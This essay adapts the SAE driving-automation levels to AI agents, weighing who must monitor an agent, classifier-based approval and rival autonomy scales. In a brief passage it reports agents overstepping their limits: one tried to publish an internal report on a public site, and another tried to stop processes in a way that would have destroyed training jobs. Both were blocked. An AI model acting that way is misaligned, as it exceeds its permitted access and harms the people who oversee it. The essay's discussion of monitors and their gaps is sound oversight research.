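Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds straight, or for ten seconds in total within thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded the ten-second limit. Another warning might not have saved anyone, because he had already received two, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash.

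The NTSB concludes from decades of research that people are "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks". It wants US standards for the systems that monitor drivers, and in 2020 it asked SAE International to help NHTSA write them. SAE never replied, and the NTSB closed the request in its 2026 report.

### Taking over at Level 3

A Level 3 user doesn't have to watch the road but must respond to a request to intervene. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies of how long that takes. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request made a sound or vibrated. They also took over faster if they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, but much of Level 3's appeal is being able to use a phone or watch a film.

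Conditions with longer average takeover times had a wider spread of times, and the spread matters more for safety than the average does. For example, suppose times follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve stretched out towards long times, with a standard deviation of half the mean. About 0.3% of drivers then need more than 10 seconds if the mean is 3 seconds, and about 9% do if it is 6 seconds. Doubling the average makes takeovers this late roughly 35 times as common. Ten seconds is the UN regulation's normal minimum before the fallback manoeuvre.

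Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, list reasons for caution. Participants knew they were in an experiment, and an average hides the much slower individuals, who are likely to crash. The meta-analysis also measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well, so a driver who grabbed the wheel after two seconds and swerved into the next lane would still have a fast takeover time.

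### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default on most individual and team plans.

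According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

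The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone, so the testers added little as a second check.

The testers worked in a test environment, and people may look harder at a command that could delete their own files. Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant confirmation is unsafe but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

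Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

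Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which may be right. But people who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, so the rate would rise with automatic approval even if nobody watched more closely. Users interrupted to supply missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. These figures don't measure how many errors users missed.

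Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while only 11% of stops are to get approval before an action. These questions reduce the user's work, but an agent can ask only about problems it has noticed.

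### Ten agents and one supervisor

Suppose one person supervises n agents, each takes a actions an hour, and the person spends s seconds checking each action. The share of the person's time this takes is

n × a × s / 3,600

Ten agents that each take 60 actions an hour produce 600 actions. At six seconds per check, one person would need 3,600 seconds, the entire hour, to check them all, with no time left to think about any of them or do other work.

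Even a lighter load causes delays, because actions don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, checks vary in length around the six-second average, and the agents don't wait for the person, then with eight agents the person is busy 80% of the time, and an action waits 24 seconds on average before the person looks at it. With nine agents, the average wait is 54 seconds. By then the agent has usually taken its next action, so the person can only correct mistakes after the fact.

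Checking fewer actions more carefully doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a one-minute check catches 90% of errors, a person who has time to check one action in ten at random will catch 9% of the errors. Choosing actions by risk works much better. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appear to be irreversible. At that rate, the ten agents would take about five irreversible actions an hour, and spending a minute on each would leave 55 minutes free. The estimate comes from a model's classification of single actions, about half of them in software engineering, so agents that send emails or payments all day would have a much higher share.

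People check less as the work gets longer. On the same interface, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### What the supervisor can see

A driver looks at the same road as the car and can notice a stopped vehicle that the car has missed, while an agent's supervisor often sees only what the agent reports. If a tool returns a wrong value and the agent repeats it, the supervisor can't see the real value. A permission prompt shows the command but not the state it will change. Anthropic now gives its classifier the list of unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and a person would need the same list to judge the command.

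However, software can usually wait for a person to respond. A car at 75 miles per hour covers about 330 metres in ten seconds, whether or not the driver responds to a takeover request. An agent that asks a question can stop for an hour without harm, as long as it stops in a stable state, so takeover time affects how long the work takes but seldom whether it is safe. This advantage disappears if the agent keeps working while the person decides, or if the task has a deadline.

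### Reviewing results instead of steps

Because most of an agent's work can wait and be undone, a person can review the outcome instead of each step. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one user describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody can review before they take effect. At 60 actions an hour, the agent would have taken 420 actions, and checking each one for six seconds would take 42 minutes spread over the night. A reviewer could instead spend 14 minutes on each pull request in the morning, when they are awake and can run the code.

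People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of permission prompts. The comparison is loose, since a user may reject a safe plan as a matter of taste, but it suggests that people read plans.

Late review can waste work. If an agent makes a serious mistake at a random point in a seven-hour run and builds on it, reviewing only at the end leaves an average of three and a half hours of work to redo. Hourly reviews would reduce that to half an hour but would require seven interruptions.

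Reviewing an agent's results afterward fails when the harm doesn't appear in them or can't be undone. In one case at Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent tried to stop processes in a way that would have destroyed large training jobs. Auto mode blocked both actions. If the report had been published, a reviewer the next morning might have found a finished report and a working link, after the report had been public all night.

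A person or program has to check such steps beforehand, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Only 17% of testers caught the dangerous command early in a session, which suggests that asking less often isn't enough to make people read carefully. The request probably also has to show what would be lost. Some irreversible steps can be made reversible for a while. For example, the program can hold outgoing emails for an hour so that a person can review the finished emails before anyone receives them.

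## Whether monitoring should define an agent's autonomy level

A user who reviews an agent's finished work has a different job from one who reads every command as it runs. J3016 separates driver support from automated driving at the equivalent point, where the person no longer has to watch the road. Under a similar rule for software agents, an agent's level would change when its user no longer has to watch it work. Most researchers who have proposed levels for agents use other criteria.

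### The case for a monitoring rule

SAE International sorts driving features by who does what because a change in what a feature does changes the person's role. The best argument for defining an agent's autonomy level by monitoring is that the person's role changes most when they no longer have to watch. Suppose an agent works for an hour and takes 60 actions. A user who has to watch is occupied for the whole hour. Approving each action in six seconds takes only six minutes in total, but the approvals are spread over the hour, so the user still can't leave. If the agent notices events itself, the user can do something else and review the result later. Better planning or faster coding gets more done in the hour, but it doesn't free the user from watching.

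The developer's job changes at the same point. While the user is watching, the design relies on the user to catch a disk-full error that the agent overlooks. Once the user may leave, the developer has to make sure that the agent receives the error and recognises it, and that the work can stop safely. SAE International describes these roles as technical, not legal, so the rule would settle who was supposed to be watching but not who pays for damage.

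*Defining AI Agents*, a survey of definitions and tests (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they were unsure how far it would go. A label stating whether users must watch the agent could clear up the misunderstanding, but it would do little about the hesitation because it wouldn't tell them what the agent might do.

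### Rival scales

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Involvement can range from direct control to light supervision. Their five levels are based on the role of the user, who may be a person or another agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
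| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help; the agent's own suggestions wait for approval |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Steps in only for blockers, such as a failure, a missing password or a consequential action |
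| L5 | Observer | Can read the logs and shut the agent down, but can't otherwise affect the work |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as a developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this with the same agent handling the same research request at every level. When an L2 agent can't open an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to get access. An L4 agent asks for login details where it finds a login screen and otherwise ignores the articles it can't open. An L5 agent changes its plan without asking anyone. The agent notices the same event at each of these levels, but the levels differ in who decides on the response.

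Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE scale to agents in general. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. At their lowest level, A.0, a system can do only what its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates. Autonomy is one of four dimensions, with efficacy, goal complexity and generality, that make up a system's "agentic profile". Their examples include AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and a Waymo car.

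Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want autonomy levels to help determine where oversight is needed. An agent that carries out a fixed workflow may need little, while one that acts independently may need more checking and monitoring. J3016 works in the opposite order, since the need for a watching driver is part of what puts a feature at Level 2. An agent that acts very freely but needs constant watching would therefore rank high on a scale of independence and low under a monitoring rule. Both rankings are reasonable, since the first measures how freely the agent acts and the second whether it can work unwatched.

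Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) that scales modelled on driving levels often mix what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need a manager's approval. They use two scales. Capability runs from C1, a tool that gives results when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5, with informal names for the person's role: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

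A reviewer first assesses the agent's capability, which sets the highest allowed level, and then lowers the allowed level if the risk there is unacceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation shouldn't deploy the system without a redesign. Zheng and colleagues applied this to a data engineering agent at their company, which they rated as highly capable but deliberately held to a lower allowed level.

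Their objection fits the popular reading of driving levels better than it fits J3016. SAE International says that the levels don't rank technical sophistication, as the Level 4 airport shuttles show. But J3016 has no separate way to record that a feature could do more than its manufacturer allows, which is useful to know about an agent.

The allowed-autonomy scale also includes something close to the monitoring rule. People supervise execution at A3 and stop supervising individual steps at A4. The lower levels fit this pattern less well, since an A1 agent carries out small tasks when called while an A2 agent only gives advice. A3 covers both actions that a person approves beforehand and unapproved actions that can be reversed or whose harm can be limited, though the person's job is rather different in each case.

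For coding agents, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adds separate assessments of the agent's capabilities and of how an organisation deploys it, because these agents write code that runs and often have direct access to systems. It uses the five user roles as one part of a larger risk score.

### Reading the level from the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score an agent's autonomy by reading the code around the model, without running the agent. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. Two of these, the actions available and the environment in which the agent runs, concern impact. The other three concern oversight: how the program coordinates its agents, whether they consult a human, and how well people can observe them. In a pilot, three researchers scored ten applications built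 on AutoGen, a framework for making agents.

Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for consulting a human, meaning that their agents never do. Four of those seven also had the kind of dashboard or explanation that makes an agent easiest to observe, so users can sometimes watch an agent that never consults them. Neither consultation nor ease of observation shows whether the user is supposed to watch. That depends on what the developer tells the user, which may not appear in the code.

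The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least about actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks. Even a setting that seems to settle the question can mislead. AutoGen has a mode that makes an agent ask for human input after every step, but if a developer also sets an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay. Someone who read only the first setting would think a person was involved throughout.

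Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. Counting approvals doesn't answer this, because the answer also depends on what the person is approving.

### Three set-ups

The monitoring rule and the user-role scale can give quite different results for the same arrangement. The next table classifies three common arrangements, with the allowed-autonomy scale for comparison. The driving levels in the second column are only the nearest equivalents.

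| Set-up | Monitoring rule | User-role scale | Allowed autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | User watches (Level 2) | L1, or L2 if the agent shares the planning | A3 |
| Overnight run told to stop on failure | Agent watches (Level 4 if it can stop safely alone, otherwise Level 3) | L4 | A4 |
| Browser agent that the user must watch | User watches (Level 2) | L2 if the user can take over, otherwise unclear | A3 |

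On the scale by Feng and colleagues, an "approver" hears from it only when something blocks the agent, so a user who approves every action is not an approver, despite the name. An agent that has to consult its user before each action has a low level of autonomy, however capable it is.

Approving an action is also different from noticing an event. Suppose a user approves a build command and the build stops because the disk is full. The agent misses the error and proposes to run the tests. The command is harmless and the approval prompt doesn't show that the build failed, so the user approves it too. In J3016's terms, the user controls whether a response goes ahead, but the agent may still be responsible for detection. If the developer expects the user to read the output as well, the user completes the monitoring. Without a clear statement that the agent is responsible for catching errors,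 the set-up should be classified as one the user monitors.

During an overnight run, the user is asleep, so the agent has to notice events itself. This is true even when it has been told to stop on failure, because it has to recognise a failure before it can stop. That instruction does affect the user's role, though. An L5 agent keeps trying until it gets past a blocker or finds a way around it, so an agent that stops and waits for its user fits L4 better.

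The nearest driving level depends on the state in which the agent stops. If it always leaves the project in working order, nobody has to respond before morning. If it sometimes stops halfway through a change and needs somebody to repair the damage at once, it is at Level 3, and its user shouldn't be asleep. Under J3016, a feature that ever relies on its user for the fallback is Level 3, even if it can usually stop safely by itself.

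The user of a browser agent has to watch it click through web pages and step in when it goes wrong. Feng and colleagues put one such agent, OpenAI's Operator, at L2, where the user is a collaborator who can take control at any time. The two schemes give the same result in this case, since a user who sees the agent stuck in a loop and takes over is doing much the same job as a driver supervising a Level 2 feature.

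If the developer then removes the option to take over and leaves only a stop button, the user has less control but just as much watching to do. The user's controls look like those of an observer, the highest level on the user-role scale, but under J3016 the user is still driving because they still have to watch.

### Watching at Level 2 and at L5

J3016's parking example shows the same conflict in a car. A driver watching from outside can only stop the car, by releasing a button, and an L5 observer can only read what an agent is doing and shut it down. They have nearly the same control, but the parking feature is Level 2, where the person is still driving, while the observer is at the highest level of the user-role scale.

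Feng and colleagues can fairly reply that an L5 agent requires no user involvement, and supervision counts as involvement, so an agent that its user *must* watch can't be at L5. Their observer may watch but doesn't have to, much as a passenger in a driverless taxi may look out of the window. On that reading, the parking driver has a duty to watch and the observer doesn't, so the schemes don't contradict each other.

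But that leaves no clear place for an agent that needs watching and offers only a stop button. It isn't L5, because it needs the user, or L2, because the user can't take over. It isn't L3 or L4 either, because the user neither advises it nor resolves blockers it has reported. The scale mostly records how a user can affect the work, so it doesn't easily represent a duty to pay attention. A monitoring rule represents that duty directly, but it treats a user who plans the whole project the same as one who only watches, if both must look out for errors.

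### No steering wheel

One objection to the monitoring rule is that agents have no counterpart to steering and speed control, which J3016 uses to define Levels 1 and 2. An agent that writes and runs its own commands can't sensibly do the equivalent of steering while its user controls the speed.

The reply is that the monitoring line doesn't depend on them. SAE International sorts features by five questions: whether the system controls steering or speed, whether it controls both, whether it also performs the OEDR, whether it performs the fallback, and whether an ODD limits it. If the first two are dropped, the other three still give four categories:

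1. The user completes the monitoring.
2. The agent monitors, and the user performs the fallback.
3. The agent does both under stated conditions.
4. The agent does both under any conditions that a competent person could handle.

This reply works, but it leaves out who plans the work. Agents differ a lot in this, and it is most of what separates an operator from a consultant. J3016 excludes strategic planning from the driving task. Even when a taxi fleet's software chooses the routes and destinations, SAE International says it does so for purposes that a user has defined. A car's destination is usually a single choice, whereas an agent asked to "improve the website" may choose dozens of goals on the way. So the four categories would need a separate entry for who sets the plan.

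### Partial monitoring

Monitoring is also usually partial. Agents notice a failed command far more often than a plausible wrong value, so an agent might be trusted to catch the first but not the second. J3016 partly accounts for this, since a driver at Level 2 handles whatever the feature's limited OEDR leaves out.

The instruction to "complete the monitoring" works in a car because one look through the windscreen covers most of what the driving feature might miss. An agent's user may have to open a file, query a database and read a web page to find three different kinds of event, so the same instruction is much vaguer. The user can follow it only if the developer also states what the agent is likely to miss.

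A stronger version of the objection is that no agent can do *complete* OEDR in open-ended software, because nobody can list everything that might happen there and a clean test record covers only the conditions tested. If Level 3 required proof of completeness, no general-purpose agent would reach it.

J3016 doesn't require proof, because the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International says a Level 5 feature wouldn't drop to Level 4 just because it couldn't handle one road. By the same logic, one missed error wouldn't change an agent's level, though it might show that the agent is bad at what it was designed to do.

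The weakness of this reply is that a developer could declare that its agent does all the monitoring and leave users to find out otherwise. Car makers face separate approval rules in many countries, but few agent developers face anything similar. An assigned level would therefore need some outside check before users could rely on it.

### Checking an assigned level

Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" for agents. The developer gives an independent body a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body runs private tests and then issues or refuses the certificate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company could serve as the certifier.

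The proposed test starts with the agent working alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If not, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The least help it needs determines its level.

This seems to conflict with the idea that developers choose the level. Suppose a developer designs a capable agent to consult its user throughout. On easy tasks it may reach the target without help, so the procedure would label it L5, although its developer built it as L3. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability. Certification would also have to establish whether the agent stops and consults its user when it is designed to.

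To test an agent under a monitoring rule, testers would introduce events while nobody was watching and count how many the agent noticed and handled. This would show how well the agent does the promised monitoring, and a poor result would be a reason to refuse the certificate. The test wouldn't reveal the intended level, because an agent designed to work with a user watching may also do well alone.

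### Names, not grades

J3016's level numbers are only names, so Level 4 may be a worse choice than Level 2 for a given purpose. People easily forget this when levels are numbered, and would with agents too, since "more autonomous" already sounds like praise. Feng and colleagues also argue that more autonomy doesn't make an agent better, and that a user who wants to learn a skill may be better off with a less autonomous one. Plain labels such as "you watch" and "you are on call" would avoid implying that a higher level is better.

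Classifying a system by its design intent is more awkward for software. According to SAE International, a feature designed for Level 4 is still Level 4, not Level 2, while its maker tests it on public roads with a test driver who must supervise it. This makes sense for a car maker because its test drivers are trained employees and its customers get the finished product.

Software companies often release unfinished products to the public under names like "preview", sometimes for years. If agents followed the same rule, a company could call its agent fully automated because full automation is the goal, while telling customers to watch every step. For agents, the label should follow the instructions that current users receive, and the developer can describe its goals separately.

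### A level needs its conditions

A level by itself also omits where it applies. SAE International acknowledges that a feature's role and its operating conditions are separate, and that J3016 combines them into one set of numbers for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature must include both its level and its ODD, a combination that J3016 calls a *usage specification*, such as "Level 3 in heavy traffic on designated motorways". The same car may offer a Level 2 feature elsewhere, and the driver uses the two in turn.

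An agent's usage specification might let the user leave it unwatched in a disposable copy of the project with no network access, but require the user to approve every change on the live website. Calling it "a Level 4 agent" without qualification would be misleading, because the user's duty depends on where the agent runs, even though the agent itself is the same.

Similarly, each autonomy certificate would cover an agent with particular tools in a particular environment, and a new tool that can change a database would require a renewal. Renewals could become burdensome because a developer may add tools every week. SAE International's usage specification is less burdensome because the manufacturer writes it, but others may not have checked it.

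### Risk and the actions allowed

Perhaps the most practical objection is that risk depends more on what an agent may do than on who is watching. An agent that makes bank transfers can do a lot of harm in the second before a watching user reacts, while an unwatched agent that looks up train times can do little.

Several rival schemes deal with this by separating the two. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which covers what an agent can do with its tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. They also point out that an L4 agent that needs one quick approval before a dangerous action may be about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none.

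Liu and colleagues put this into a calculation. Their framework rates an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, how many systems it can reach, how widely harm could spread and whether its actions can be undone. The highest risk tier applies if any dimension scores 3 or if the agent is at L5. Suppose an agent scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on its authority to act, because it can complete payments. Its average is

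(11 × 1 + 3) / 12 ≈ 1.17

which by itself would suggest low risk. The rule about single high scores puts the agent in the top tier anyway, even if its user is an L1 operator. The calculator agent would also land in the top tier if it were at L5, which seems too strict and shows how hard it is to get a sensible risk rating out of a label for autonomy.

A defender of the monitoring rule can accept all this. J3016 says that its levels imply no judgement of performance, and that nobody should conclude from a level that a feature is unsafe. Users can learn what they have to do from the monitoring rule, and what is at stake from a separate statement of permitted actions. The objection does rule out using monitoring levels alone to decide which agents need regulation.

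### Sheridan and the user on call

The category in which the agent monitors and the user performs the fallback also has critics. With William Verplank, the engineer Thomas Sheridan devised an influential ten-level scale of automation for operating undersea vehicles remotely. In a 2019 critique of J3016's Level 3, Sheridan and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that the definition depends on the user responding appropriately when prompted, which no design can guarantee. The 2021 definition still contains the "expectation" that the user will do so.

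The criticism matters for agents because so many of them rely on a user who is somewhere nearby. If that user is in a meeting, the arrangement exists on paper only. Suppose an agent asks for help, and its user replies in time on 70% of occasions. If waiting is unsafe, 30% of the requests end badly. If the agent can pause safely 90% of the time, the share falls to

0.3 × 0.1 = 3%

Sheridan's criticism is so serious for cars because a car on a motorway has few good ways to pause. Software agents usually have better ways to pause, so the on-call category is more defensible for them. It is still a poor choice for work that can't wait, such as responding to a cyberattack in progress. For such work, the developer should either build an agent that can perform the fallback itself or tell the user to monitor the agent.

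Stating the category honestly would already be an improvement. Users who are told "You are on call, and the agent may be unable to wait for more than ten minutes" can plan around that duty or decline it.

### Emergency braking and outside classifiers

SAE International gives levels only to features that automate driving on a sustained basis. It excludes features that inform or warn the driver and those that intervene briefly to avoid a crash, such as automatic emergency braking, which leaves the driver's role unchanged.

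Many agents run alongside a classifier, a separate model that checks incoming text or blocks dangerous commands. Under the J3016 approach, a classifier that only warns the user would count as a warning system, and one that occasionally blocks a command would count as emergency braking, so adding either wouldn't raise the agent's level. This is sensible because a user who had to watch for errors without the classifier still has to with it. A classifier that looks for stolen passwords or blocks forbidden commands may not detect that an agent has reported a build that never happened.

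The comparison with emergency braking is weaker when the classifier replaces the user's approvals, as in Anthropic's auto mode. Each block is brief, but the classifier keeps checking throughout the run and the user's role changes, so J3016's reason for leaving out emergency braking doesn't apply.

SAE International's treatment of higher levels offers a better model. In a car that does all its own driving, emergency braking is part of what the driving system does rather than a separate device. For an unwatched agent, "the system" should likewise include the classifier and the program around the model. An agent's level under a monitoring rule would then depend on whether the whole system notices and handles events without the user, and a classifier that only blocks harmful commands does only part of that.

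Swapping the classifier could therefore change the user's duties even if the model stays the same. A developer who publishes an autonomy level for a model without its surrounding program tells the user little about whether they need to monitor the agent.

### Stating who watches for what

A middle option is to drop the single level and state who monitors each kind of event and under what conditions. J3016 does a little of this at Level 3, where the system monitors the road and the user responds to evident faults in the car.

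The next table is an example for a coding agent that works overnight in a disposable copy of a project.

| Event | Who notices it | Conditions | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command fails with an error | Agent | The surrounding program passes on exit codes and keeps errors when it shortens output | Read the final report |
| Plausible wrong value | Agent, but only in part | A second source exists to check against | Review results before using them |
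| Colleague edits the same file | Ordinary program | It compares file versions before each write | Settle conflicts |
| Hostile text | Detector and agent, in part | The copy holds no passwords and has no network access | Review changes before accepting them |
| Time or money runs low | Ordinary program | It keeps enough in reserve for a safe stop | Nothing |
| Attempt to act outside the copy | Ordinary program, which blocks it | The limits cover every route out | Answer the request in the morning |

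This is much more informative than "Level 4". A tester can check each row separately, and a developer can improve one row without making claims about the others. A poor record on wrong values also stays visible when the record on error messages is good.

Unlike J3016, the table includes a duty to review the work afterwards. J3016 defines monitoring as real-time work, since a driver can't undo a collision by reviewing the trip later. This agent works on a disposable copy, so its user can reject a bad change in the morning before it affects anyone. The user can therefore sleep while it runs, even if the agent's monitoring is incomplete, as long as somebody catches the remaining errors before they matter.

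But if even one row of a detailed table requires the user to watch while the agent works, the user has to be there for the whole run. An agent that handles five kinds of event perfectly but needs a person to look out for a sixth saves hardly any of that person's time. The most demanding row therefore determines the user's overall duty, and a monitoring level would describe that duty. The level can serve as a summary for users, with the table as the evidence behind it.

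Few users would read a table like this before every task, and some would wrongly assume that a long list is complete. The rows also overlap, so the agent might follow the wrong one. For example, a full disk is a plain error in the disposable copy, but on a live server it can be a sign that the agent is working in the wrong place. The conditions column helps only if something checks those conditions during the run.

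The table also needs a rule for events that fit no row. For a Level 2 car, the rule is implicit, because the driver is responsible for everything the feature doesn't handle. An unwatched agent has no one in that role. The developer can tell it to stop whenever it meets something unfamiliar, but that covers only what the agent recognises as unfamiliar. Any other event that fits no row has to wait for the morning review, so the agent should take only actions that can still be undone by then.
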